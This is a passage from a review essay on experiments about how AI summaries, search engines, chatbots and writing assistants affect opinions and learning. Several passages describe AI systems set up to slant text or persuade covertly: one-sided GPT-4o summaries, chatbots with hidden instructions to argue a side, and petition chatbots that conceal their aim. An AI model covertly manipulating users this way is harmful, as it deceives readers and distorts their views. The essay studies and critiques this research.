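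Demand effects do not cancel in this way. Participants knew the messages were meant to support them, saw their earlier answer marked on the slider, and repeated the routine two dozen times. Their shifts also grew slightly over the session, by about 0.15 points per trial, perhaps because they increasingly trusted the AI or sensed what the researchers expected.

### Text that AI models pass along

Language models shorten or rewrite many texts before people read them, sometimes more than once. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied an extreme version of this in *Lost Before Translation*. They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only that output and the same instruction. This process continued for 100 steps, and then the model wrote a final version for a human reader.

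Relaying pulled the tone of a text toward the middle. The researchers started with ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners, whose expressed confidence ran from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and all ten ended up near 4.4. The resulting tone resembles the plain tone that moved people most in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Readers also found the relayed versions more credible. On a seven-point scale, they rated a hedged text 3.78 before relaying and 4.42 after, and an emphatic text 3.42 before and 4.31 after. But relaying changed the content as well as the tone. The original hedged text says that people's preferences "might simply shift elsewhere", while the relayed version says that people typically make up the saved calories later in the day.

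Another experiment in the series measured opinion and attitude certainty separately. The original 273-word text set out four considerations about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Free expression and educational value counted in favour, while physical safety and the university's reputation counted against. Participants read a two-sentence relayed version that left out all the arguments, only naming the four considerations as the pillars of a framework and adding that success requires balancing them.

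About 200 people read one version or the other and answered on seven-point scales:

| | Original text | Relayed text |
|---|---|---|
| Support for hosting the speaker | 4.84 | 4.71 |
| Attitude certainty | 5.31 | 4.61 |
| Text presented both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |

Support differed little between the groups, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Readers of the relayed text were 0.70 points less certain, or nearly 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale. They also gave physical safety more weight in forming their opinion (4.43 versus 4.00 on a five-point scale), although the relayed text covers safety no more than it covers the other three considerations.

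Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that readers became less certain because the text had lost its arguments. The experiment shows only that people who read the two-sentence version were less certain than people who read the full arguments. Nobody rated their certainty before reading, and every group read a text, so the full arguments may have made people more certain while the two-sentence version had no effect. The drop in perceived balance is also ambiguous. The relayed text favours neither side, and readers may have thought that a text without arguments had not presented both sides. The result therefore provides little evidence about the effects of one-sided text.

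It also doesn't prove that support was unaffected. With groups this small, the data are compatible with a difference in support of up to about half a point, or 9 points on a 100-point scale. An effect of 2 to 4 points on that scale, which is typical of a single short message on a familiar issue, could have gone undetected.

Even so, the gap in certainty without a clear gap in support is hard to see on a slider like the one Wu and colleagues used. If the speaker's supporters and opponents both become less sure and move toward 50, the average stays the same. Wu and colleagues' measure of belief strength would detect that movement, but a single slider could not show whether people had become less sure or more moderate. The reinforcement Wu and colleagues found could likewise be stronger support, greater certainty or both.

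In a further experiment with a text about data privacy, people who read the relayed version also rated their understanding of the issue lower, averaging 3.39 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.71 for the other group. They seem to have noticed that they had learned little.

A news story about library renovations became slanted when it was relayed, although no one had asked for a slant. In the original, a councilman who voted against the project warns of cost overruns and cites a parks project that went 40 per cent over budget, while the library director calls the investment a turning point for public education. The relayed version omits both people and the praise, and presents "significant risks", including overruns of up to 40 per cent, as established facts about the libraries. Readers of this version answered 42 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 81 per cent for the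 original, and were less likely to say they had enough information to form an opinion. Support for the project did not differ significantly between the two versions.

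## AI summaries at the top of search results

People worried about search engines shaping opinions long before search engines wrote any text. A search engine decides which pages come first, and most people read little else. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) tested whether reordering the results alone could change votes. AI summaries give the search engine a second kind of influence, because it now also writes the text at the top of the page.

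### Biased rankings

Epstein and Robertson's paper, which Epstein (2023) later attached to testimony for the US Senate, describes five experiments. In each of the first three, 102 people from the San Diego area considered the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, which they knew almost nothing about. Participants read short biographies, rated both candidates and said which one they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine that listed 30 real web pages, six to a screen, and answered the same questions again.

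Everyone could open the same 30 pages. One group saw the pages that favoured Gillard first and those that favoured Abbott last. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. The second and third experiments disguised the bias by moving one result for the other candidate up to fourth or third place. A fourth experiment repeated the third online with 2,100 Americans. The last experiment took place in India during the 2014 parliamentary election, with 2,150 undecided voters and three candidates.

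Epstein and Robertson express the results as "vote manipulation power". If *x* people in the biased groups chose the favoured candidate before searching and *x′* chose that candidate afterwards, then:

vote manipulation power = (*x′* − *x*) / *x*

This is a relative increase, so it is larger than the net share of participants who switched to the favoured candidate. The vote counts give both figures:

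| Experiment | People in biased groups | Chose favoured candidate before | Chose favoured candidate after | Vote manipulation power | Net gain as share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, undisguised | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22.1% |
| San Diego, lightly disguised | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 27.9% |
| San Diego, more disguised | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16.2% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
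| India, real election | 2,150 | 728 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The Indian result is the most relevant to real elections because those voters knew the candidates well and a campaign was under way. The net gain was about a fifth of the gain in the American online experiment.

Epstein and Robertson nevertheless concluded that a vote manipulation power of at least 20 per cent "should be relatively easy to achieve in real elections". They support this with a figure of 24.5 per cent from the later part of the Indian experiment, after a local consultant had improved the rankings. The figure was 12.3 per cent before the researchers dropped 28 people who had moved against the favoured candidate. They argue that a search company with detailed profiles of its users would not send biased rankings to people likely to react that way. But the researchers identified these people from their final answers, which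 is much easier than predicting how they would react.

The difference changes their estimate of how close an election must be for biased rankings to decide it. In a two-person race, they multiply the share of voters who are online, the share of those who are undecided, and vote manipulation power. With 80 per cent online, 10 per cent undecided and a power of 25 per cent, biased rankings could overturn a winning margin of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. With the 10.6 per cent from India, the margin is about 0.8 points.

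The American experiments probably exaggerate the effect, because the search engine was almost the only source of information participants had. The researchers also wanted undecided participants, and people with strong views on a debated topic are less likely to change them. All five experiments measured votes immediately after a single search, and Epstein and Robertson accept that the effect may be short-lived. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces larger shifts, but this does not show how long a shift lasts. The five experiments show what a search company could do, but they did not examine a real company's rankings, so they provide no evidence that any company has done it.

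Few participants noticed the bias. In the first San Diego experiment a quarter noticed it, and in the third nobody did. In the American online experiment, the 120 people who noticed moved toward the favoured candidate at least as much as the others. Epstein and Robertson asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, so they probably missed some who had noticed.

### Why the top of the page matters

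Epstein and Robertson explain the effect mainly by primacy, the tendency to remember the first items in a list better and give them more weight. A related tendency is anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first piece of information when making a judgement. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* adds an explanation based on habit. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is usually right. People learn to trust top results, and keep trusting them when a question has no single right answer.

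In all three explanations, people give a result more weight because of its position. But position also affects which results people read. Participants in San Diego spent most of their time on the first screen, where nearly every result favoured the same candidate, so they may have changed their votes simply because they had read more arguments for that candidate. *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tim Draws and colleagues that fits this account. In that work, attitudes shift when search results overrepresent one viewpoint.

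An early test suggests that a text box above the search results partly replaces reading. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* compared biased rankings with and without an answer box. People with the box opened an average of 3.35 results instead of 4.25, but were about as likely to end up with the favoured candidate. Vote manipulation power was 48.7 per cent with the box and 44.1 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

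### One-sided summaries on a mock results page

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first experiments on AI summaries in search. In April 2025, the researchers used Prolific to recruit 2,004 American adults, chosen to reflect the population in age, sex and party. Each person saw a mock results page for a question about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food.

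Every page listed 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms, and four with neutral information, such as what pasteurization involves. One group saw only these results. The other four groups also saw a summary of about 100 words, headed "AI Overview", which stressed either benefits or harms and appeared either at the top or in the middle of the page.

GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the search results, with instructions to highlight only one side. The favourable summary of raw milk says that it can help people who are lactose intolerant, may protect children from asthma and allergies, is thought to strengthen the immune system, and keeps nutrients that pasteurization reduces. The summary doesn't mention E. coli, Salmonella or bird flu, which other results on the same page warn about.

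Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The researchers measured attitudes by averaging three ratings, from bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. They also asked how likely people were to consume the product, and how far they supported a policy such as restricting sales of raw milk. The effects, compared with the group that saw no summary, were as follows:

| | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
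|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 SD more favourable | 0.27 SD less favourable |
| Intention to consume | 0.09 SD higher (not significant) | 0.21 SD lower |
| Policy view | 0.04 SD more favourable (not significant) | 0.23 SD less favourable |

On attitudes, the two kinds of summary had nearly equal effects in opposite directions, equivalent to 7.5 and 8 points on a 0-to-100 scale.

Xu and colleagues report that the summaries changed all three outcomes, based on joint tests that combine the two comparisons in the table. A joint test can be significant when only one of the comparisons is, and this happened for intentions and policy views. The harm summaries changed both, while the benefit summaries had no significant effect on either. The researchers had planned to test the comparisons separately, and they explain in the paper that they switched to joint tests after registering that plan.

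When the researchers directly compared the effects of harm and benefit summaries, they found no significant difference for intentions (*p* = 0.27) or policy views (*p* = 0.10), so the results do not establish that harm summaries are more persuasive. Benefit summaries may have had a small effect that the experiment could not detect.

The policy scores are also confusing, because participants rated their support for restrictions, yet their scores fell after they read about harms. Presumably the researchers reversed the scale, so that a lower score means more support for restrictions. Otherwise, reading that a product was dangerous would have made people less willing to restrict it. If the scale is reversed, the benefit summaries moved policy views by about 1 point out of 100 and the harm summaries by about 7. The short policy messages that Bai and colleagues tested moved support by 2 to 4 points.

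### Does the summary have to come first?

Moving the summary from the top of the page to the middle removed a third to a half of its effect on attitudes. The average attitude score was 3.43 without a summary. A benefit summary raised it to 3.89 at the top of the page and 3.74 in the middle, while a harm summary lowered it to 2.92 at the top and 3.17 in the middle. If anchoring or primacy were the main reason for these effects, moving the summary should have removed most of them.

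The extra effect of top placement was small, at 0.10 SD for benefits and 0.17 SD for harms, and only the effect for harms was significant on its own. Placement made no detectable difference to intentions or policy views. This is weak support for anchoring, although some people may have read the summary first even when it was in the middle of the page, because a box of text stands out there.

Repetition could explain much of the rest. According to the researchers, everything in the summaries was also in the results below or above them. So someone who read a whole page with a benefit summary saw each of the main benefits twice and each of the harms once. People who saw a summary also spent longer on the page, an average of 99 seconds compared with 86 in the control group. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in reading times across all five groups, but all four groups with a summary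 took longer than the control group, as one would expect if they had more to read.

The experiment also does not show that it matters who wrote the summary, because no group saw the same text under a human editor's name or without a label. About a fifth of participants answered wrongly when asked whether the page had contained an AI summary, but leaving them out hardly changed the results.

### Familiarity and trust in AI

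The benefit summaries had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who were less familiar with the topic. The harm summaries changed attitudes by about the same amount whether or not people knew the topic well. This could mean that people have already heard the warnings about products such as artificial sweeteners but not the arguments in their favour, though nobody tested that.

Trust in AI made a larger difference. A benefit summary changed attitudes by 0.375 points on average, and this effect grew by 0.25 points for each extra point of trust on a six-point scale. People who trusted AI more also responded more strongly to harm summaries in their intentions and policy views, though not in their attitudes.

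Both findings are weaker because participants rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, which could have changed their ratings. A person who has just read a clear summary of fluoride research may feel more familiar with fluoride, and someone who found the summary convincing may report more trust in AI as a result. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity late on purpose, because asking earlier would have drawn attention to the topic.

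Participants who remembered reading a summary rated summaries about harms as more useful than ones about benefits, but did not trust them more. They were also no more or less willing to switch the feature off.

### What a static page leaves out

Participants in this experiment saw one page about a subject they had not chosen. They could not click on any result, and the results had invented web addresses so that no familiar name would affect trust. In an ordinary search, a reader who doubts that raw milk prevents allergies can open the study, or notice that the claim comes from a dairy's website.

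Being able to click on other results protects readers only if they do so, and summaries make them less likely to. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, cite a randomized field experiment in which Google's summaries reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38 per cent. Searches that ended without any click rose by 33 per cent, and users were no more satisfied. A mock search page without links may therefore resemble real use more closely than it seems to.

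The slant of the summaries was less realistic, because the researchers told GPT-4o to write about only one side and then assigned the summaries at random. In real searches, people choose the question and its wording, which affects the answer. The researchers measured attitudes only once, within minutes, and did not ask people how certain they were, so the experiment does not show whether a summary makes readers more confident in views they already hold.

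### Results pages combined with podcasts

The experiment by Wang, He and colleagues can help separate the effects of the order of information from those of its content, although they designed it to answer a different question. They had 483 Americans use a search results page and listen to an AI-generated podcast about the same topic, with some starting with the search page and others with the podcast. The six topics included abortion, gun control and whether obesity is a disease. Participants gave their opinion on a seven-point scale at the start and after each medium.

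The researchers slanted the search results pages only by changing the order, putting either supporting or opposing results first. Every page drew on an evenly balanced set of ten results, which an AI overview summarized with no instruction to take a side. To slant the podcasts, the researchers told Google's NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into a conversation between two synthetic voices, to focus on sources that supported one view. Each medium also had a neutral version.

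Whether people heard the podcast first or second had no significant effect on how much their attitudes changed, so the statistics do not support the paper's headline finding that those who heard it first changed more. The paper does report a difference in the general level of attitudes, but in the model this difference comes mainly from people's starting attitudes, before they had heard or read anything. About 41 per cent of people ended with the same opinion they had started with, whichever medium came first.

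Two of the eight comparisons between slanted and neutral versions were statistically significant, and both measured change during the podcast. Supportive podcasts that came first raised agreement by 0.64 points more than neutral ones did, or nearly 11 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Opposing podcasts that followed a results page lowered agreement by 0.51 points more than neutral ones did. All four podcast comparisons went in the expected direction, but three of the four for results pages went in the opposite direction.

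Among people who saw the results page first, the data rule out an effect of more than about 5 points out of 100 from biased ranking in the expected direction. This is hard to reconcile with the large shifts in the San Diego experiments. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* cites 15 papers as partial or full replications of the original effect. The difference may be because Wang, He and colleagues used familiar topics, on which many people already had opinions, and showed ten results instead of 30, so more people may have seen both sides. The AI overview may also have reduced the effect by presenting both sides at the top of a slanted list.

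The pattern suggests that leaving out one side changes opinions more than listing it second. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two significant results are modest and the researchers made eight comparisons. The podcasts also used full sentences and a human-sounding delivery, which could have made them more persuasive regardless of slant. The researchers asked participants three times how certain they were of their beliefs but did not analyse the answers in the paper.

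### How often real summaries take sides

More than two billion people see Google's AI Overviews, which appear by default, whereas people choose to open a chatbot. The overviews' influence on opinion depends on how often they appear for contested questions and how often they favour one side.

Estimates of how often Google shows an AI Overview vary widely with the kind of search. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery sent Google 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7 per cent of all these searches, 26.6 per cent of those about health and 7.5 per cent of those about politics. They appeared for 64.7 per cent of searches phrased as questions and 9.5 per cent of the rest. More than half of the trending searches were about sport, so they are not typical of searches in general.

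*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI overviews appeared for 93.8 per cent of questions about what a particular American politician is known for. Google may well withhold overviews for fast-moving political news while showing them for settled questions about the same people. Someone who types a full question about a contested topic is therefore quite likely to see a summary.

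The same study provides the best figure on how often the overviews take sides. In December 2025 the researchers entered 1,000 debate questions into Google, such as whether militaries should use robots and whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming. Of the overviews Google returned, 33.4 per cent began with a yes-or-no type of answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chatbot model with access to search, began 5.6 per cent of its answers this way.

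Grossman and colleagues counted only how the summaries began, and a summary that opens with "yes" may still present both positions, just as one that opens neutrally may be one-sided. Some of the questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, also have answers that many people would not consider controversial. Their figure of a third is therefore a rough indicator of how often Google's summaries take a position, not an estimate of how often they omit the other side.

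*DeepTRACE* (2025) looked at whole answers to debate questions, though from products other than these search summaries. The "deep research" modes of several AI systems, which search at length before writing a report, gave one-sided answers to most of the questions. The rate was 54.7 per cent for GPT-5 and 94.8 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot. It also found that ordinary AI search engines often gave one-sided answers in very confident language.

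Fact-checking a summary won't reveal this kind of slant. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery compared 98,020 claims in Google's overviews with the pages they cited and found no adequate support for 11.0 per cent, most often because the cited pages did not mention the claim. A summary whose claims are all supported could still present only one side, as did the raw milk summaries, which drew every point from the search results. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) cites research in which both AI summaries of people's online posts and the reference summaries underrepresented some of the views in those posts.

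The effect of a slanted summary also depends on the direction of the slant. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) reports earlier research in which AI search answers tended to follow the bias implied in the question. Someone who asks why raw milk is good for you would read about benefits, and someone who asks why it is dangerous would read about bacteria. Summaries like these would mostly strengthen existing opinions and push people further apart. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), however, cites research suggesting that most AI search engines lean left on politics, health and the environment, which would push everyone in the same direction. The same system could have both tendencies.

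Small changes in the wording of a search can alter the summary even when the meaning stays the same. Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 searches, such as changing "what is" to "what's". The overlap between the sources behind Google's overviews, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 after an edit, compared with 0.69 when the researchers repeated the identical search. The more the sources differed, the more the text of the summaries differed. Two people with the same question about fluoride may therefore read different summaries, and an auditor who enters it once will see only one.

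## Search engines and chatbots compared as ways to learn about a debate

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided which side a text would favour. People who look up a debate usually use a tool that nobody has told to take a side. A search engine gives them a list of pages to open and reconcile, while a chatbot does that work for them and writes one answer. Chatbot users might therefore learn less, possibly without noticing.

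### Counting arguments before and after

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, compared search engines and chatbots on contested questions. They recruited people through Prolific and gave each person one of four statements: that bottled water should be banned, that social media is good for society, that more people should become vegetarian, or that students should have to wear school uniforms. They analysed the answers of 194 people.

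Participants listed arguments for and against the statement, rated their agreement on a seven-point scale and briefly explained their position. The researchers then randomly assigned them to use a search engine or a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. Everyone had to enter at least one query and could continue for as long as they liked. Afterwards they repeated the first tasks and also said how certain they were of their opinion and how much they felt they had learned.

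The researchers measured learning in two ways. "Argument expansion" is the number of arguments in a person's second list that were not in the first. The researchers had planned to subtract the length of the first list from the length of the second, but most people didn't repeat their earlier arguments, so someone who wrote three arguments before and three different ones afterwards would have scored zero instead of three. "Critical reasoning" is scored from 0 to 4, with up to two points for a coherent explanation and up to two for the perspectives it mentions. GPT-5 mini did most of the scoring, and its scores agreed closely with a researcher's on samples of 20 responses.

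The two groups had very similar results:

| | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed | 2.77 | 2.58 |
| Critical reasoning (0 to 4) | 2.82 | 2.85 |
| Attitude certainty (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 4.36 |
| Perceived learning (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.88 |
| Opinion unchanged | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| Opinion strengthened | 16.3% | 17.7% |
| Opinion weakened | 12.2% | 11.5% |
| Opinion flipped | 5.1% | 3.1% |
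| Time spent with the tool | 479 seconds | 329 seconds |

Chatbot users spent nearly 50% more time than search engine users, either because they found the conversation more engaging or because the answers took longer to read. The two groups otherwise differed little.

### What a study of 194 people can miss

These results are weak evidence that the tools have the same effects. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen planned for 202 participants, enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. For argument expansion, half a standard deviation is about one argument per person, and the average was below three. The slanted search summaries that Xu and colleagues tested changed attitudes by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

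Judging roughly from the paper's standard errors, chatbot users could have gained anywhere from 0.4 fewer arguments than search users to 0.8 more. Their certainty could have been about 5 points higher or lower than search users' on a 0-to-100 scale, and their perceived learning about 8 points higher or lower. The study would probably have missed even a difference as large as the opinion change from a typical short AI message.

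The study also can't show whether either tool made people more certain, because it measured certainty only at the end and had no group that used neither tool. Average certainty was 4.37 out of 5, which left little room at the top of the scale for a difference to appear. Participants may have been nearly as certain before the study, since most people have already heard arguments about school uniforms and vegetarianism.

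That familiarity also makes the count of new arguments harder to interpret. A person who has already written that uniforms save parents money may think of a second argument when asked again, whatever she has read in between. Because no group made both lists without using a tool in between, it is unclear how many of the 2.6 to 2.8 new arguments came from the tools.

Differences in design may help explain why far fewer ratings changed in *Search or Chat?* than in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues used a slider, which registered much smaller moves than a seven-point scale, and their AI replies took a side. In *Search or Chat?*, the logs suggested that both the search engine and the chatbot generally covered the topics well. Its sample was also unusual, with 68 per cent of participants living in South Africa and 87 per cent holding at least a bachelor's degree.

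Participants who started with strong opinions listed fewer new arguments and reasoned less well with either tool. Among chatbot users, those who scored low on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong, did better than those who scored high. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen had not predicted this second result, which comes from small groups. They suggest that people's existing opinions and traits may matter more than the tool they use, which is plausible, although these comparisons were exploratory.

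### Shallower knowledge from summaries

Much larger experiments found a disadvantage for AI. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People researched a practical subject, then wrote advice about it for someone else.

Hedrih (2026) describes several of the designs in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, and used Google or ChatGPT to look up how to do it. In the second, 1,979 people typed one query and all received the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. A third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview as sources of advice on living more healthily. The second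 design is especially useful because it rules out the possibility that one tool found better facts.

People who read summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into writing their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their texts were shorter and more alike. In another experiment, 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from rated the AI-based advice as less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

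Adding links to the summaries did not solve the problem. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* describes an experiment with about 800 people in which ChatGPT linked to its sources. Only about one in four participants opened any of the links.

Melumad and Yun inferred "shallower knowledge" from what participants said about their learning and from the advice they wrote, not from test scores. People who write thin advice may know little, or they may know more than they make the effort to write down. Participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so low effort could account for part of the difference. Planting vegetables is also not a contested topic, so a reader can learn to do it without hearing opposing views.

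The first two experiments each had roughly six to ten times as many participants as *Search or Chat?*, so they could detect much smaller differences. The tasks may matter too. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen asked for arguments on both sides, which prompts people to search their memory for the side they would otherwise neglect. Writing a letter to a friend involves no such prompt and depends more on the writer's own effort. The chatbot users in *Search or Chat?* also spent two and a half minutes longer with their tool than search users did, while summary readers in the larger experiments spent less time. If people learn less from summaries mainly because they put in less effort, as Melumad and Yun argue, the extra time may have made up for it.

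Smaller studies of students disagree in the same way. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024) had 91 students research a disputed scientific question with ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT users reported less mental effort but explored the question in less depth. Divekar (2025) found that students interacted differently with a language model than with a search engine, but found no difference in what they learned.

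### Political knowledge in the British trials

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether people believed more true statements and fewer false ones after using a search engine or a chatbot. In a survey just after Britain's general election in July 2024, 32 per cent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 per cent of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks.

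*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey and the experiments that followed. In the main comparison, 1,147 people rated 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, half true and half false. Each person researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model), and then rated all the statements again. The other two topics served as a control, to measure how much the ratings changed without research.

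The researchers measured how much belief in true statements rose relative to belief in false ones on the researched topics, and compared this with the same change on the other topics. Research improved accuracy by 0.26 in the units of their statistical model (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 0.32). The chatbot groups improved by 0.02 more than the search group (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished slightly faster, taking an average of 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search users.

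Chatbots clearly taught people something, but the data don't quite support the claim that they teach as much as a search engine. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show that the tools were equivalent, the whole interval would need to fit inside that range, but it extends beyond both ends. Chatbots could have improved accuracy by anywhere from about a third less than searching did to 50% more.

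A second trial with 1,711 people compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions given hidden instructions either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Accuracy improved by about the same amount in all cases, with a difference of 0.03 (interval −0.06 to 0.12). Luettgau and colleagues conclude that these instructions did not change people's views beyond what an ordinary chatbot does, but the figure they report can't establish this because it averages over chatbots that argued for opposite sides. If half of them pushed people toward a statement and half pushed people away from it, everyone's views could have changed while the average stayed the same. The trial provides some evidence that slanted chatbots did not make people worse on average at telling true statements from false ones, but little evidence about whether they persuaded anyone.

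Opinions changed in the main trial even though nobody had slanted the tools to persuade people. Researching a topic raised agreement with progressive statements relative to conservative ones by 0.23 in the model's units, and the change was similar for chatbots and search. The available information may have leaned progressive, or people may have changed their minds because they learned accurate facts.

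Results from the United States are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no help in two nationally representative experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantively from Google users in either learning or confidence.

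These comparisons may already be out of date. Most of the chatbots in the British trials answered without searching the web, and the search condition did not include AI summaries. Many chatbots now search the web and many search engines now show AI-written answers, so a user may get nearly the same text from both.

### Feeling informed and answering correctly

People judge how much they know partly by how easily an explanation reads, so their self-rated knowledge can differ from their test scores. After reading a clear answer about a traffic charge, a reader may feel she understands the scheme until someone asks her who is exempt. She may also recognise a fact when she sees it but be unable to recall it the next day.

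*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) analyses 397 conversations with a chatbot about political issues. It records the change in people's knowledge scores separately from the change in how confident they were that they understood the issue. A person whose confidence rises by more than her score has become more overconfident, even if she has learned something.

The best experiment on this point is Ash, Galletta and Opocher's *BallotBot*. In October 2024, they enrolled 1,463 people in California, shortly before the state voted on a higher minimum wage, wider powers to control rents, and tougher penalties for some drug and theft offences. Half could read the state's official voter guide on a web page, and the others could question a chatbot, built on GPT-4o mini, that drew its answers from the same guide.

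Participants then took a quiz about one of the proposals while they still had access to their tool, and rated their confidence in their answers. On detailed questions, chatbot users were 18 per cent more accurate and 10 per cent faster. On basic questions, which the beginning of the guide answered, they were no more accurate. Their overall confidence did not change significantly, but they were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer.

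This finding contradicts the simple worry that a fluent chatbot makes people overconfident. But the case was favourable, because the chatbot worked from the official guide, which contains arguments for and against each proposal. The researchers also compared the chatbot with one long document, which is easier to outperform than a search engine. And they asked people how confident they were in particular answers, which is a narrower question than how well they understand rent control.

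The quiz mainly tested how well people could find answers. When Ash and colleagues tested participants again a week later without either tool, the two groups had similar scores. People who had chosen to use the chatbot more during that week scored higher, but they may already have been keener to learn.

Web searches left people confident in wrong answers long before chatbots existed. In the 2008 paper *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making*, people answered questions before and after searching online. Of those who were wrong before searching, 55.3 per cent were confident or very confident in their answers, compared with 82.0 per cent of those who were wrong afterwards. The two groups only partly overlap, because many people corrected their answers in between, and those who were still wrong may have been unusually stubborn.

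Self-rated knowledge can be a misleading measure of learning. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), people who tried a chatbot that gives voting advice mostly agreed that they had "gained more understanding of the political landscape", with a median of 5 out of 7. People who liked AI and people who frequently used chatbots reported larger gains. Daily users had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a higher gain than people who rarely or never used one. They may have learned more because they knew how to question a chatbot, or they may have rated their learning higher because the tool was familiar.

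*Comparison of ChatGPT and Internet Research for Clinical Research and Decision-Making*, a small trial in occupational medicine, reports that participants' ratings of their own competence improved significantly more with ChatGPT than with their usual online research. But the ChatGPT group started with poorer ratings, and both groups ended with the same average, 3.4. The larger improvement could simply reflect this uneven start, especially since only 29 people answered the final questions.

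*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes research in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported greater cognitive engagement but did worse on tests than a group that studied by traditional methods. Melumad and Yun found that people who read AI summaries said they had learned less than people who searched, so AI text does not always make people overrate what they know.

### Does one-sided text make people feel better informed?

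No published experiment appears to show that one-sided AI text raises self-rated knowledge. The effect is plausible, because a text without objections may be easier to follow and seem complete. But in the main experiments on slanted messages and search summaries, participants reported their knowledge or familiarity only once, so the experiments could not measure a change.

The closest study is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026). Its chatbots tried to persuade people to sign real British petitions, such as one on protecting trees, without revealing that aim. A control group chatted about a neutral subject, such as recycling or antibiotics. The researchers asked people how much they had learned, and checked whether the chatbot versions that scored higher also had larger effects on what people did. This comparison could help explain why some versions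 persuade better, but it can't show whether leaving out the other side makes people feel better informed, because all the persuasive versions argued for the petition.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's relayed text about data privacy doesn't settle the question either, because it had lost much of its content, and people may react differently to a text with a lot of detail about one side.

A suitable experiment would have one group read a one-sided text, a second read a two-sided text of the same length, and a third read about something unrelated. Participants would rate their own knowledge before and after reading, then take a test on both sides' arguments. If the one-sided readers felt as well informed as the two-sided readers but knew far fewer of the opposing arguments, the text would have given them a false sense of knowing the debate, whether or not it changed their opinion.

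## Writing assistants and chatbots with an undisclosed slant

People who write a post about a debate may be less alert to influence from a program that offers to finish their sentences than people who look the debate up are to what they read. Readers know that the arguments are other people's, while writers are trying to put their own views into words. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a program can change what people write and the opinions they report afterwards.

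### Suggestions that favoured one answer

The researchers recruited 1,506 Americans through Prolific and showed them a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. Everyone had to write a reply of at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote without help, and the rest had a writing assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When people in the assisted group stopped typing for about a second and a half, the assistant suggested a continuation of their sentence in grey text, which they could accept word by word with the tab key.

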